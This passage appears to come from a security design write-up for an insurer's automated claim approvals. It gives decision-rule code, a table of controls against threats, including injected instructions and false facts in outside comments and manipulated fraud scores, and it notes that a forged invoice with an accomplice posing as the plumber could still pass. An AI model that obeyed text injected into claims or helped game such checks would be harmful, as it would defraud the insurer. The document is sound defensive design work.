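The new decision rule calculates the payment from the invoice and treats the model's score as one condition among several:

```
amount = sum(line.quantity * line.unit_price for line in invoice)

if fraud_risk is None or not value_checks_pass(claim):
    send_to_handler(claim)
elif fraud_risk >= 30 or amount > 5000:
    send_to_handler(claim)
elif approved_last_90_days(claim) + amount > 5000:
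    send_to_handler(claim)
elif approved_today() + amount > 750000:
    send_to_handler(claim)
elif fraud_risk >= 20 and not plumber_confirms(claim):
    send_to_handler(claim)
else:
    approve_and_hold(claim, amount, days=2)
```

`value_checks_pass` compares the dates, the invoice total, the unit prices and the floor area with the insurer's records. The 90-day total covers the policy, the address and the bank account.

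| Control | Threat | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels and the Provenance Gate | Instructions, false facts and arguments in outside comments | True comments have no effect until somebody checks them |
| Fixed schema versions and a strict parser | Edited definitions, missing scores and misread numbers | Every change needs a test, and unreadable answers go to handlers |
| Sums and comparisons in code | False totals, inflated prices and contradictory dates | Some honest claims fail the checks |
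| A call to the plumber for scores from 20 to 29 | Forged invoices and small shifts in the score | About 40 calls a day |
| The 90-day total | Split claims | Honest customers with repeated damage wait longer |
| The daily limit | A large attack on many claims at once | A hard frost could send hundreds of honest claims to handlers |
| The two-day hold and random reviews | Manipulated claims with very low scores | No payments within minutes, and about 15 more reviews a day |
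| No payment without a completed review | A deliberately overloaded queue | Customers wait longer during an attack |

A forged invoice could still get through if its prices were ordinary and an accomplice answered the phone as the plumber. The insurer would then lose at most $5,000 per policy in 90 days, unless a random review caught the claim first.

The extra work for handlers is the hardest drawback to avoid. If the value checks wrongly stop 25 of the 300 claims that would otherwise qualify each day, handlers receive those as well as their usual 200 and the 15 random reviews. They would then have 240 claims a day and the capacity to review 250. A fraudster could make the queue grow by adding only 11 claims a day, so the insurer would have to hire more handlers before switching on the new rule.
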